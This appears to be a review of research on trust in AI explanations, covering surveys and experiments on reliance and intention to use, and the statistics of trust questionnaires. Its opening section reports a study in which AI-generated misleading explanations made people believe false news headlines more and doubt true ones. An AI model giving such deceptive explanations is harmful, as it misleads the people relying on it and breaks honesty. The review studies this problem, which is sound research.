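*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misleading explanations change what people believe about the news. Its 589 participants rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict of true or false and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations that the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model.

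Wrong verdicts did most to mislead people, but misleading explanations made the effect considerably worse. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a misleading explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may have a simpler cause than misleading explanations being more persuasive. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it, but can lower it a lot when a misleading one contradicts it.

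When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, people who reported more trust in it were more easily swayed. The extra effect of adding an explanation did not depend significantly on trust, so sceptics were not clearly less susceptible to that effect. However, participants rated their trust only after the task, and being persuaded by the AI may have led them to rate it more highly.

### When does trust follow correctness?

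Expertise helps people notice wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues, the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was 0.70 points wider among clinicians with more than ten years' experience. In the study of exam problems, people who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without any explanation, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Choudhury and colleagues also cite a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but relied little on the AI overall.

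Expertise does not fully protect people from following wrong advice. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, also cited by Choudhury and colleagues, many radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed inaccurate advice. Feeling knowledgeable may even do harm. In an earlier version of the headline study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who considered themselves well informed about a false headline believed it more after a misleading explanation. But participants rated their own knowledge and were not tested on it, so real knowledge might have had the opposite effect.

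Right and wrong answers are harder to tell apart when the question is **difficult**. The clinicians' trust gap between correct and wrong answers was 0.33 points narrower on cases they found difficult, though this result is also exploratory. Researchers often choose hard questions to make sure participants need the AI, so their studies tend to understate how well people recognise its mistakes in everyday use. But people have most reason to consult an AI when a question is hard for them.

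Evidence lets people check an answer without relying on what they already know. Links did this for the factual questions, and in a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance when participants had the evidence at hand. Sometimes the question itself contains all the evidence a reader needs. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an experiment on verbal logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In it, 80 people each answered ten problems with help from an AI that got six of them right.

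With explanations written by a language model, participants accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with the right one. With the AI's answer alone, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. Their final accuracy was 72.5% with the explanations and 48.5% without. Accuracy was also much higher with the language model's explanations than with explanations by human experts or a display of probabilities. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between these three conditions, so trust ratings alone would not have shown most of the benefit.

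The same kind of explanation did not help with visual puzzles. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people who saw explanations for these puzzles corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic problem line by line, but it is harder to check a verbal description of shapes. This may explain the different results, but the two experiments also used different language models, so one set of explanations may have been better. Each group also had only 20 people.

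**The type of explanation** matters most when it changes what people can check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well explanations help readers judge whether an answer is right. They sort cases into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the explanation. They then find the share of correct judgements in each group when readers do have the explanation, and average the four shares:

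v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

The score gives the model's right and wrong answers equal weight, so poor explanations can't score well just because the model is accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time, but will score only 0.5 because they judge all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly.

Zhu and colleagues used other language models as readers in most of their tests. They also compared the models' judgments with those of 19 students on 40 maths problems and found moderate agreement. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference too small to mean much in a group of that size. They were already good at the task, so explanations could do little to improve their judgments.

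More accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. Simplifying explanations, organising them better, or making them sound less certain when the model was unsure did not reliably help. Scores improved with two methods that gave readers information the original explanation lacked. On factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. On maths problems, the explanation pointed out where the model's other attempts at the problem had gone differently. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but if people resemble the AI readers in this respect, users will be less likely to catch the remaining ones unless they also get something to check them against.

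## Do people who trust a system intend to use it, and do they use it?

People who report more trust in an AI system usually say they are more willing to use it, and they tend to follow its advice more often. Trust is more closely related to intention to use than to explanations, but the strength of its relation to intention varies widely between surveys. Hardly any of the surveys check whether people went on to use the system. Nearly all the studies below measure trust in the system, and none measures trust in the explanation.

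### The technology acceptance model

Much of this research builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a system will help with a task, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it will take little effort. According to the model, both beliefs make people more willing to use a system, which makes them more likely to use it. A radiologist might expect a tool to find tumours that she would miss, but still not want to use it if it adds two minutes to every image.

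Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues later expanded the model into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It includes expected performance and expected effort, which closely resemble Davis's two beliefs. It adds social influence (whether people who matter to the user think they should use the system) and facilitating conditions, such as equipment and technical help. In the original theory, facilitating conditions mainly affect use rather than intention, because people who intend to use a system still can't do so without working equipment.

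Neither model originally included trust or explainability, and researchers have added them in different places. Some treat trust as a direct influence on intention, alongside usefulness. *Factors influencing medical students' adoption of AI educational agents* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an indirect influence, as earlier research by David Gefen's team had done. In its model, people who trust a system expect it to perform better, and this expectation makes them want to use it. Researchers usually place explainability before trust, or before a person's general attitude to the system.

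Researchers draw arrows to show which factors they assume affect others, and estimate a coefficient for each arrow. If they leave out the arrow from trust to intention to use, they can't detect a direct effect of trust on intention, however strong it is.

### From perceived performance to trust to intention

Shin and Chan-Olmsted (2023) surveyed 1,052 people in the United States for *User Perceptions and Trust of Explainable Machine Learning Fake News Detectors* and found that trust was the strongest predictor of intention to use a fake news detector. Everyone saw the same example of output from dEFEND, a program that detects fake news and gives reasons for its verdict. They rated its performance, how well they could work with it, how capable it was of deciding alone and its complexity, and then rated their trust in it and their intention to use it.

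Shin and Chan-Olmsted analyzed people's intention to use a detector, adding factors in three steps. User characteristics, such as age and general trust in AI, explained 31% of the variance in intention. Adding opinions of the detector raised this to 58%, and adding trust in the detector raised it to 71%.

| Opinion of the detector | Coefficient for trust | Coefficient for intention, without trust in the analysis | Coefficient for intention, with trust in the analysis |
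|---|---|---|---|
| Performs well | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Can decide alone | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Works well with the user | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Is complex | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

These figures are standardised coefficients, so we can combine them in a simple path model. The coefficient is 0.38 from perceived performance to trust and 0.67 from trust to intention. Their product, 0.25, is the part of the relation between performance and intention that goes through trust. Adding the direct part, 0.06, gives the 0.31 in the third column.

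Trust therefore accounts for about four fifths of the relation between perceived performance and intention, and for nearly all of the relation between deciding alone and intention. The figures would be the same if people who already wanted to use the detector trusted it more as a result. Wanting to use AI can come first, as in Choudhury and colleagues' study, where clinicians' intention before the task predicted their trust during it.

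The 0.67 probably also overstates the relation, because one trust item was "I would rely on it without hesitation" and one intention item was "I would use it without hesitation". Someone who agreed with the first would be very unlikely to disagree with the second.

The survey also can't show whether the detector's explanations made any difference, because everyone saw the same output, which included an explanation.

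### When trust adds little

Trust was a much weaker predictor of intention to use in *Understanding Trust in GenAI* (Bilal, Öörni and Mezei, 2026). The survey's 262 participants, mostly students and other young adults in Sweden, the United Kingdom and Finland, read an academic task and an AI's response, which included a short explanation. They then rated the response and their willingness to use such tools in academic work.

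Intention to use the AI correlated at 0.40 with trust, 0.60 with perceived reliability and 0.64 with perceived explanation quality. When all three were in the same analysis, reliability and explanation quality had coefficients of 0.24 and 0.23, while trust had a coefficient of 0.06, which was not significant (p = 0.218). Trust therefore added almost nothing to the prediction of intention beyond the other two measures.

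Bilal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliability and explanation quality affect intention to use partly through trust. But they tested the two factors separately, so in the test of reliability, for example, some of the effect of explanation quality can be counted as an effect of trust, because people who liked the explanation also tended to trust the AI. The paper's correlations also imply that the indirect effects through trust are roughly 0.07 each, about half the reported 0.15 and 0.12.

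Question wording may explain why trust mattered so much more for the fake-news detector. Shin and Chan-Olmsted's trust items resemble their intention items, whereas Bilal and colleagues' example of a trust item includes the belief that the AI "provides reliable output". A trust measure that largely reflects perceived reliability adds little once the analysis includes reliability.

In Bilal and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of AI were less willing to use it (r = −0.45), perhaps because they had learned to be critical of it, whereas more experienced people in the fake-news survey were slightly more willing. Bilal and colleagues' participants rated their intention to use AI in their academic work at only 2.43 out of 7 on average, so most were unenthusiastic.

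Zhao and colleagues surveyed 155 medical students in Wuhan who had just tried an AI teaching tool. The students watched a 20-minute video and then talked to a virtual teaching assistant and a virtual patient. In the study's extended UTAUT model, trust affects intention to use the tool only through expected performance. The coefficients were 0.254 from trust to expected performance and 0.297 from expected performance to intention, so trust's indirect effect was about 0.075. Intention was directly related to ease of use (0.362) and facilitating conditions (0.258), but barely to social influence (0.038).

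The students' trust and their intention had a plain correlation of 0.85, far higher than the modelled effect of 0.075. The difference arises because trust also correlated at 0.87 to 0.88 with expected performance, ease of use and facilitating conditions. The model has direct paths to intention from these three factors but not from trust, so it attributes nearly all of the association with intention to them.

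The correlations among the survey's nine measures were all between 0.78 and 0.92. Students who liked the tool seem to have given it high marks for everything, so it is nearly impossible to tell which of their opinions mattered. Even perceived risk rose with expected performance. Zhao and colleagues treat this as support for their prediction that risk lowers expected performance, but they describe a high score on the risk measure as high risk in one place and low risk in another.

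### Explainability and intention

Explainability can be related to intention in a model that does not include trust. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals. The nurses assess patients on arrival, and an AI system recommends how urgently each patient needs treatment. All had used the system for at least three months, so they had far more experience with it than participants in the other surveys had with theirs.

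Nurses who found the recommendations more explainable had a more favourable attitude to the system (coefficient 0.385), and nurses with a more favourable attitude were more willing to keep using it (0.629). Multiplying the coefficients gives an indirect effect of explainability on willingness to keep using the system of 0.24. The attitude score measured the nurses' overall opinion of using the system, which is broader than trust. For example, a nurse could like a system because it saves time and still check every recommendation.

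Other conditions at work mattered about as much as explainability. Attitudes were more favourable among nurses who thought the system suited their work (0.483) and among those who felt able to question or override it without being blamed (0.401). Good explanations may not help nurses much if they expect to be blamed for disagreeing with the AI.

Attitude might also be less strongly associated with intention to use a system when nurses see it as risky. The coefficient between attitude and intention was 0.77 among nurses who saw little risk of errors or legal trouble and 0.49 among those who saw more. The evidence for this difference is borderline, because the p-value was 0.039 but the 95% confidence interval included zero.

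### How strong is the relation on average?

In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, trust and intention to use had an average correlation of 0.409, which means they share about 17% of their variance. Explainability and trust share just under 4% in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis, where the average correlation was 0.196.

These averages roughly indicate how much explanations could increase people's willingness to use AI by raising trust. If explanations affected intention only through trust, the correlation between explanations and intention would be 0.196 × 0.409, or about 0.08. An experiment would need about 1,200 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Explanations may also affect intention in other ways, such as by making a system more useful, so the total effect could be larger. In Bilal and colleagues' survey, explanation quality was related to intention even when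 trust was held constant.

The comparison between the two averages is uncertain, because meta-analyses can produce different averages for the same relation. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) combined 104 articles on trust in AI, covering robots and plain algorithms as well as chatbots. The average correlation between trust and the AI's performance was 0.24, even after correcting for unreliable measurement, a step that normally raises correlations. Zhang and colleagues' figure for performance was 0.430. If the studies they combined tend to produce high correlations, their figure for trust and intention may be high as well.

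Yu's average correlation between trust and transparency, which includes explanations, was 0.26 with the same correction, fairly close to Atf and Lewis's figure. In Yu's data, then, transparency and performance were about equally related to trust, whereas comparing the other two meta-analyses suggests that performance is twice as strongly related to it. The estimated true correlations for transparency varied widely, with 80% between 0.01 and 0.51.

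Yu also points out that researchers have studied the causes of trust much more than its consequences. Some define trust as an intention, such as being willto accept an AI's recommendations. A correlation between trust in this sense and intention to use arises partly because both are measures of intention.

### Changing what people know about a system

The surveys above only recorded people's opinions. A stronger test is to give people different information about a system and see whether their trust and their intention to use it change together. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) did this by showing 340 US patients labels for an imaginary AI smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight ways, including the watch's accuracy, whether it had regulatory approval and whether a healthcare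 professional checked its results.

In the first of two experiments, patients compared 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the device they would be more likely to use. In the second, they saw four labels one at a time and rated each device on five-point scales. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a device in the first experiment and the odds ratio for a higher rating in the second.

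| Information on the label | Choosing it as more trusted | Choosing it for use | "I would trust the results" | Likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| Regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 | 1.26 (not significant) | 1.73 |
| Professional oversight | +15.5 | +17.9 | 1.21 (not significant) | 1.47 |
| Advantage over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 | 0.83 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |
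| Expert endorsement | +7.3 | +9.0 | 1.30 | 1.17 (not significant) |

When patients compared devices, approval increased their trust more than any other information did, and more than it increased their willingness to use the device. Approval also made patients less likely to say that they had doubts about the device (odds ratio 0.61) or would seek a second opinion (0.63). These results contradict the last two columns, which seem to show that approval and oversight make people more willing to use a device without making them trust it more.

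The analysis may have hidden part of the effect on trust. When Zhu and colleagues estimated the effects on trust and intention in the second experiment, they controlled for how credible patients found the label. They had measured credibility with the statement "I trust the information on this label". Approval and oversight both made labels more credible. If a credible label makes people trust the device, controlling for credibility removes this part of the effect. This could also explain why an advantage over usual care had a clear effect on choices in the first experiment but none on ratings in the second.

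Trust and intention mostly rose together, and high performance clearly increased both in each experiment. In some groups of patients, however, approval increased trust much more than intention. Among those whose last routine check-up was at least a year ago, approval raised the chance of choosing a device as more trusted by 12.9 percentage points, but the chance of choosing it for use by only 4.0. Among patients with lower health literacy, the figures were 13.6 and 5.8. These groups were small, but the results fit the idea that official approval can make a device look trustworthy to people who still don't want to use it.

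Many patients were apparently willing to use the watch even though they would want a doctor to confirm its results. They said they would trust the results in 71% of their ratings and were likely to use the watch in 72%, but they would have doubts about it in 44% and would seek a second opinion in 63%.

The labels described the watch in general and did not explain individual alerts. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to facts about a system, and explanations of individual outputs could have different effects.

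### Do people act on the trust they report?

People can say they intend to use a system and then not use it, so a better test is whether people who report more trust also rely on the system more. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026; not the Warren and colleagues who studied confidence indicators) tested this with 208 online participants. The participants imagined that their job was publishing verdicts on whether claims were true. For each of eight claims, they saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents the AI had used as evidence. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was right about half of the claims.

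One group read an explanation of the verdict, and a second read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the system on ten statements.

| What participants did | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict | 0.425 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
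| Said they had used the explanation | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Said they had used the evidence | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.16 |

People who trusted the system more followed it more often, but trust and following shared only 18% of their variance. This figure may be slightly too high, because some of the trust statements concerned willingness to act on the AI's information. Trust was more weakly related to the influence of explanations and evidence (7% and 8% of variance), which participants reported themselves.

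The negative correlation with evidence has two plausible explanations. People who distrusted the AI may have checked its sources, as one participant described: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so people who read the sources may also have found mistakes and trusted it less as a result.

The paper also gives a negative correlation between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures can't be right if the overall correlation is 0.425, because the groups had similar average trust and followed the AI about equally often. They average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation for evidence, so they probably belong to that measure.

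Following the AI more often was not necessarily better, because four of its eight verdicts were wrong. Someone who trusted it enough to use every verdict would have published all four. Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could often tell them apart. Warren and colleagues do not report whether participants who trusted the AI more were better or worse at this.

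Explanations made people check the AI less but did not significantly change how much they reported trusting it. In the group without a real explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Average trust, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 32.0 without explanations and 33.4 and 33.9 with them. A trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in checking.

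In the medical-advice experiment that Rong and colleagues list, behaviour also changed without a significant change in trust. In Papenmeier and colleagues' tweet experiment, the group that reported the most trust in the best model was the least likely to adopt the model's mistakes.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.425, which compares people with one another. A trusting person may follow almost any system more than a sceptical person does, yet the version of a system with the highest trust ratings may not be the one people follow most. Developers therefore need to measure reliance directly to learn how a new explanation affects it.

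### From intention to everyday use

Following advice for half an hour in an experiment is also different from choosing to use a system for months. None of the surveys above followed people long enough to see whether they did what they intended. Zhao and colleagues recorded how much AI-generated text students requested each day, but their model includes only the students' stated intentions. Jiang and colleagues surveyed nurses who already used their system but did not measure how often the nurses accepted its recommendations.

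People's trust in a system may not match their use of it. Yu cites Lee and See's warning that researchers who treat behaviour as a measure of trust may mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for trust. An overworked nurse may accept recommendations she would otherwise question, while one who is confident in her own judgement may ignore a system she considers reliable. A student may trust a teaching tool but be unable to use it without a suitable computer and a stable connection. When a hospital builds AI into its normal procedures, staff may use it every day whether or not they trust it.

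## How much of a correlation comes from the way trust is measured?

Part of a correlation can come from the questionnaire itself, especially when people rate trust and the other variable in one sitting. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will score high on both scales. Some trust scales also include questions about willingness to use the system, which overlap with measures of intention to use. Random error weakens correlations and can hide a real relation. Nearly all the scales below measure trust in the system or its advice, and researchers have tested very few of the scales that ask about explanations.

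### Two ratings from one person

Some people agree with almost any statement, some avoid the ends of a scale, and a person in a good mood may give everything high ratings. These habits and moods make scores on different scales correlate. Psychologists call this distortion common method bias.

Suppose a survey measures trust in a chatbot and intention to use it, and the two attitudes are completely unrelated. A quarter of the variance in each score comes from the same response style, and the rest comes from the attitude itself and from chance. If each score has a variance of 1, the only thing the scores share is the 0.25 that comes from style, so their correlation is 0.25. When the two scales contain different shares of style, m₁ and m₂, the correlation is:

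r from style alone = √(m₁ × m₂)

A correlation of 0.25 is higher than Atf and Lewis's average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Style would have to make up about 41% of the variance in both scales to produce Zhang and colleagues' correlation of 0.409 between trust and intention to use.

Response style could account for a quarter of the variance in trust ratings, but that estimate is probably high. When clinicians rated AI recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, stable differences between participants and between cases explained about 32% of the variance in trust beyond what the other measures explained. Response style is only part of that, because some clinicians really are more trusting than others and some cases were more convincing. Choudhury and colleagues also mention response style as a possible reason why each person's trust in one recommendation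 resembled their trust in the next.

The validation study by Scharowski and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much a habit of choosing high numbers affects the correlations. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 and 0.46. If trust and distrust are opposites, the two values in each pair should add up to zero, but the habit would raise both. Half their sum estimates the increase, which is 0.12 for positive feelings and 0.07 for negative ones. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for a second scale, which measures trust in the particular situation.

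A tendency to choose high numbers may add roughly 0.1 to a correlation between two ratings. That would be half of the average correlation between explainability and trust, if that average came entirely from ratings, and a quarter of the average correlation between trust and intention to use. The estimate leaves out mood and general liking, which raise trust and lower distrust, so their effects cancel out when the two ratings are added. It also assumes that trust and distrust are opposites, which Scharowski and colleagues dispute.

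### Is the problem overstated?

Philip Podsakoff and colleagues argued in a widely cited 2003 review that researchers should take common method bias seriously. Paul Spector replied in *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006) that people who warned about the bias had turned a real possibility into something of an urban legend. If sharing a questionnaire were enough to inflate correlations, he argued, all the measures on a questionnaire should correlate, and often they don't.

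The evidence from surveys of AI users is mixed. In Bilal and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of AI were less willing to use it (r = −0.45), so a shared questionnaire doesn't make every correlation positive. But in Zhao and colleagues' survey, a general liking for the teaching tool seems to have influenced every answer.

Spector's argument also has a gap, because a correlation near zero doesn't prove that response style had no effect; it could have cancelled out a real negative relation. Still, the argument is a good reason not to dismiss every survey just because people answered all the questions themselves.

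### Remedies

Researchers can ask about trust first and intention to use a week later. This removes the effect of a passing mood, but not of a lasting tendency to agree with survey statements. Some participants also won't come back for the second survey. Trust may change during the week too, which would lower the correlation for a reason unrelated to mood.

Mixing positive and negative statements stops people who agree with everything from getting a high trust score. However, people misread negative statements, particularly ones containing "not", which adds error to the scores. For example, the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues includes the statement that the AI "is NOT truthful in providing information to me". A participant who misses the "NOT" will give the opposite of the answer they meant.

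Harman's test is a popular statistical check for whether one factor explains most of the variance in all the answers. If the largest factor explains less than half, researchers often conclude that bias is not a problem. This is weak reassurance, because style made up only a quarter of the variance in the example above yet produced the whole correlation.

A better check is to include a scale on an unrelated topic, such as attitudes to gardening. If gardening correlates at 0.10 with the other measures, style may be responsible, and researchers can adjust for it:

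adjusted r = (r − r_marker) / (1 − r_marker)

If the marker correlation is 0.10, an observed correlation of 0.409 falls to 0.34 after correction. It is hard to find a marker topic that has nothing to do with trust in AI but invites the same habits of answering. Gardening might not work, for example, because people who love it may be wary of technology.

The most reliable way to keep response style from inflating a correlation is to measure one of the two variables without ratings. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI, which response style can't have inflated because participants chose whether to use each verdict. Response style also can't create a difference between groups when researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, since both groups will contain about the same number of people who tend to give high ratings.

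### Scales that overlap

Two scales can also correlate because their questions overlap. One of the three questions behind Choudhury and colleagues' trust score is "How likely are you to act upon the AI-based recommendation?", which is close to a question about intention. Some of the relationship they found between wanting to use AI and trusting it may therefore be a relationship between intending to use AI and intending to act on its recommendations.

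Suppose two questions about trust each correlate at 0.30 with intention to use, a third question, about acting on the advice, correlates with it at 0.60, and all three questions correlate at 0.70 with each other. The average of the two trust questions then correlates at 0.33 with intention. Adding the third question to the average raises the correlation to 0.45, although nobody's trust or intention has changed.

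The clinicians hardly distinguished between the three questions. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale, was between 0.87 and 0.96 across the cases. With three questions, this implies that the answers correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. In 300 of the 1,428 ratings, the clinician gave all three questions the lowest mark or all three the highest. Choudhury and colleagues treat the high alpha as a strength, and it does mean the score contains little random error. But it could also mean that clinicians gave all three questions the same mark without considering them separately. Analysing the trust question on its own would show how much the overlap matters.

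### From trust to "subjective reliance"

In the fact-checking study, participants rated ten statements to measure their trust in the AI. Two concern the AI's competence, two its honesty and two the good intentions behind it. The other four concern depending on its information, relying on it, acting on it and using it without hesitation. The statements come from scales that Harrison McKnight and colleagues developed in 2002 for shopping websites, and the study calls them "trust belief and intention scales". Adding all ten ratings together mixes beliefs about the AI with willingness to rely on it.

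In January 2026, Warren and colleagues called the total "subjective trust". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis submitted that July, includes the study as a chapter but calls the same total "subjective reliance". The correlations are the same in both versions, including the 0.26 between the total and using the AI's explanations.

The new name changes what these numbers mean. Under the old name, 0.26 suggests that people who trust an AI make more use of its explanations. The result is much less surprising under the new name, because it then suggests that people who feel ready to rely on an AI say that they rely on its explanations. Neither name fits all ten statements, because some are about beliefs, such as whether the system is honest, and others are about being ready to act on its information. Scoring the first six and the last four separately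 would show whether beliefs about the AI predict behaviour by themselves.

Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) also mix trust with reliance. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* quotes Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but then defines trust as "Users' reliance that the system and its output is accurate" and accepts both questionnaires and behaviour as measures of it. According to Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, only a minority of studies explicitly define trust, so readers often have to work out what a study measured from its questions.

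### Which kind of reliance?

The choice of behavioural measure can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose an AI gives ten answers, seven of them right. Anna trusts it completely and accepts all ten. Ben is wary and accepts only the seven right ones. If other users resemble these two, trust will correlate positively with how often people follow the AI and negatively with how often they correctly accept or reject its answers.

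For this reason, Raees and Papangelis argue in their April 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They add that simple agreement with the AI doesn't show it either.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, out of 729 search results, that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance directly. They left out experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 represent the more careful part of the field. Twenty of the 22 also used ratings. The review found that researchers define appropriate reliance in three different ways and use different formulas for it, so even results that share the name are hard to compare. Twenty of the experiments tested novices, so it remains unclear how the measures work for experts who can check the advice.

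### Do two scales measure different things?

Researchers can test for overlap by comparing how well two statistical models fit the answers, one with a single attitude behind all the questions and one with two. Scharowski and colleagues' evidence for separating trust from distrust came from such a comparison.

| Measure of fit | Desired value | One attitude | Two attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
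| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

Researchers could run the same comparison on questions about trust and intention to use.

A second test, by Claes Fornell and David Larcker, compares how closely a scale's questions agree with how strongly the scale correlates with another. It measures agreement by the average variance extracted (AVE), the average share of variance in the questions that the underlying attitude explains. Each scale's AVE should be larger than the squared correlation between the two scales. The lowest AVE for Choudhury and colleagues' trust score was 0.76, so the score could pass its half of the test even if its correlation with another scale were as high as 0.87.

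A stricter test divides the average correlation between questions from different scales by the average correlation between questions from the same scale. If questions correlate at 0.70 within each scale and 0.63 between the two scales, the ratio is 0.90. Researchers usually treat a ratio above 0.85 or 0.90 as a warning that the scales measure the same thing.

All these tests detect patterns in the answers but don't show what caused them. Questions with similar wording, like those in Shin and Chan-Olmsted's survey, may make two attitudes look like one, and negative wording can make a single attitude look like two. The tests are also of little use when a study has only one question on intention, as Choudhury and colleagues' did. A more convincing approach, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, is to measure each attitude in at least two ways, such as with a questionnaire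 and an interview. Two measures of trust should then agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of intention.

### How random error hides a relation

People misread questions, change their minds and hesitate between a 4 and a 5. The reliability of a scale is the share of its variance that does not come from such random error. Error weakens correlations, by an amount that Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

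observed r = true r × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the true correlation between trust and intention is 0.50 and the scales have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, researchers will observe a correlation of 0.32 on average. With reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.88, which Scharowski and colleagues found for trust and distrust, they would observe 0.45.

Poor scales can easily make a study miss a real correlation. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of 100 people with perfect measures has about an 86% chance of finding a significant result. If the study instead measures each variable with a single question that has a reliability of 0.50, the expected correlation drops to 0.15 and the chance to about 32%. Experiments on explanations are affected too, even though the researchers know exactly who saw one. A true correlation of 0.20 between seeing an explanation and trust would shrink to 0.14 if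 the trust question had a reliability of 0.50. This may be one reason why so many small experiments find no difference.

Measures of behaviour also contain random error. Warren and colleagues observed only eight decisions per person, which give a rough estimate of how readily someone follows an AI. If those decisions had a reliability of 0.50 and the trust score had a reliability of 0.90, the observed correlation of 0.425 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.63.

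Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate true correlations, as Yu did in the meta-analysis of trust in AI at work. But Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, includes response style in the reliable variance, because style is consistent from one question to the next. In the example of the two unrelated attitudes, if 50% of the variance in each scale comes from attitude, 25% from style and 25% from error, alpha would be about 0.75. Correcting for reliability would then raise the observed correlation from 0.25 to 0.33, even though the true correlation is zero.

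### When style and error meet

Since style raises correlations and error lowers them, they can cancel out. Charles Lance and colleagues concluded in 2010, from data in which researchers had measured the same traits in several ways, that the two effects nearly balance on average. How well they balance in a particular study depends on the strength of the true relation. For the scales just described, the figures are:

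| True correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 |

The way trust is measured makes weak correlations look stronger than they are and strong ones look weaker. A survey correlation of 0.3 between how explainable people think a system is and how much they trust it is therefore more doubtful than one of 0.6 between trust and intention to use it, unless the questions overlap.

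Style and error together can also make one attitude look like two. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust. If the two were exact opposites and style made up 10% of the variance in each score, in line with the rough estimate from people's moods, the expected correlation would be −0.71, given the reliabilities they reported. This doesn't prove that distrust is just low trust, but the gap between −0.70 and −1 is not good evidence against it.

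### How well have researchers tested trust scales?

Validating a questionnaire means collecting evidence that it measures what it should. Mangold and colleagues reviewed 65 user studies of explainable AI and checked how many of the questionnaires had been at least partly validated.

| What the questionnaire measured | Questionnaires | At least partly validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 28 | 4 (14%) |
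| How easy the system is to understand | 18 | 5 (28%) |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 (6%) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 (7%) |

An unvalidated questionnaire may still work well, but nobody has checked. Only 26 of the 65 studies measured either of the things in the last two rows, which are the most worrying for research on explanations. Researchers outside explainable AI also invent new questions. Kohn et al. (2021) describe novice researchers' use of untested measures as a "troubling tendency" in research on automation generally.

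Using a well-known scale doesn't fully solve the problem. Even the popular one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury has weaknesses in how it was developed. Its creators tested single words that people associate with trust, but the finished scale uses full statements. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert assessment of the scale, they did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The groups of words they used to decide the scale's structure also seem to come from ratings of trust between people.

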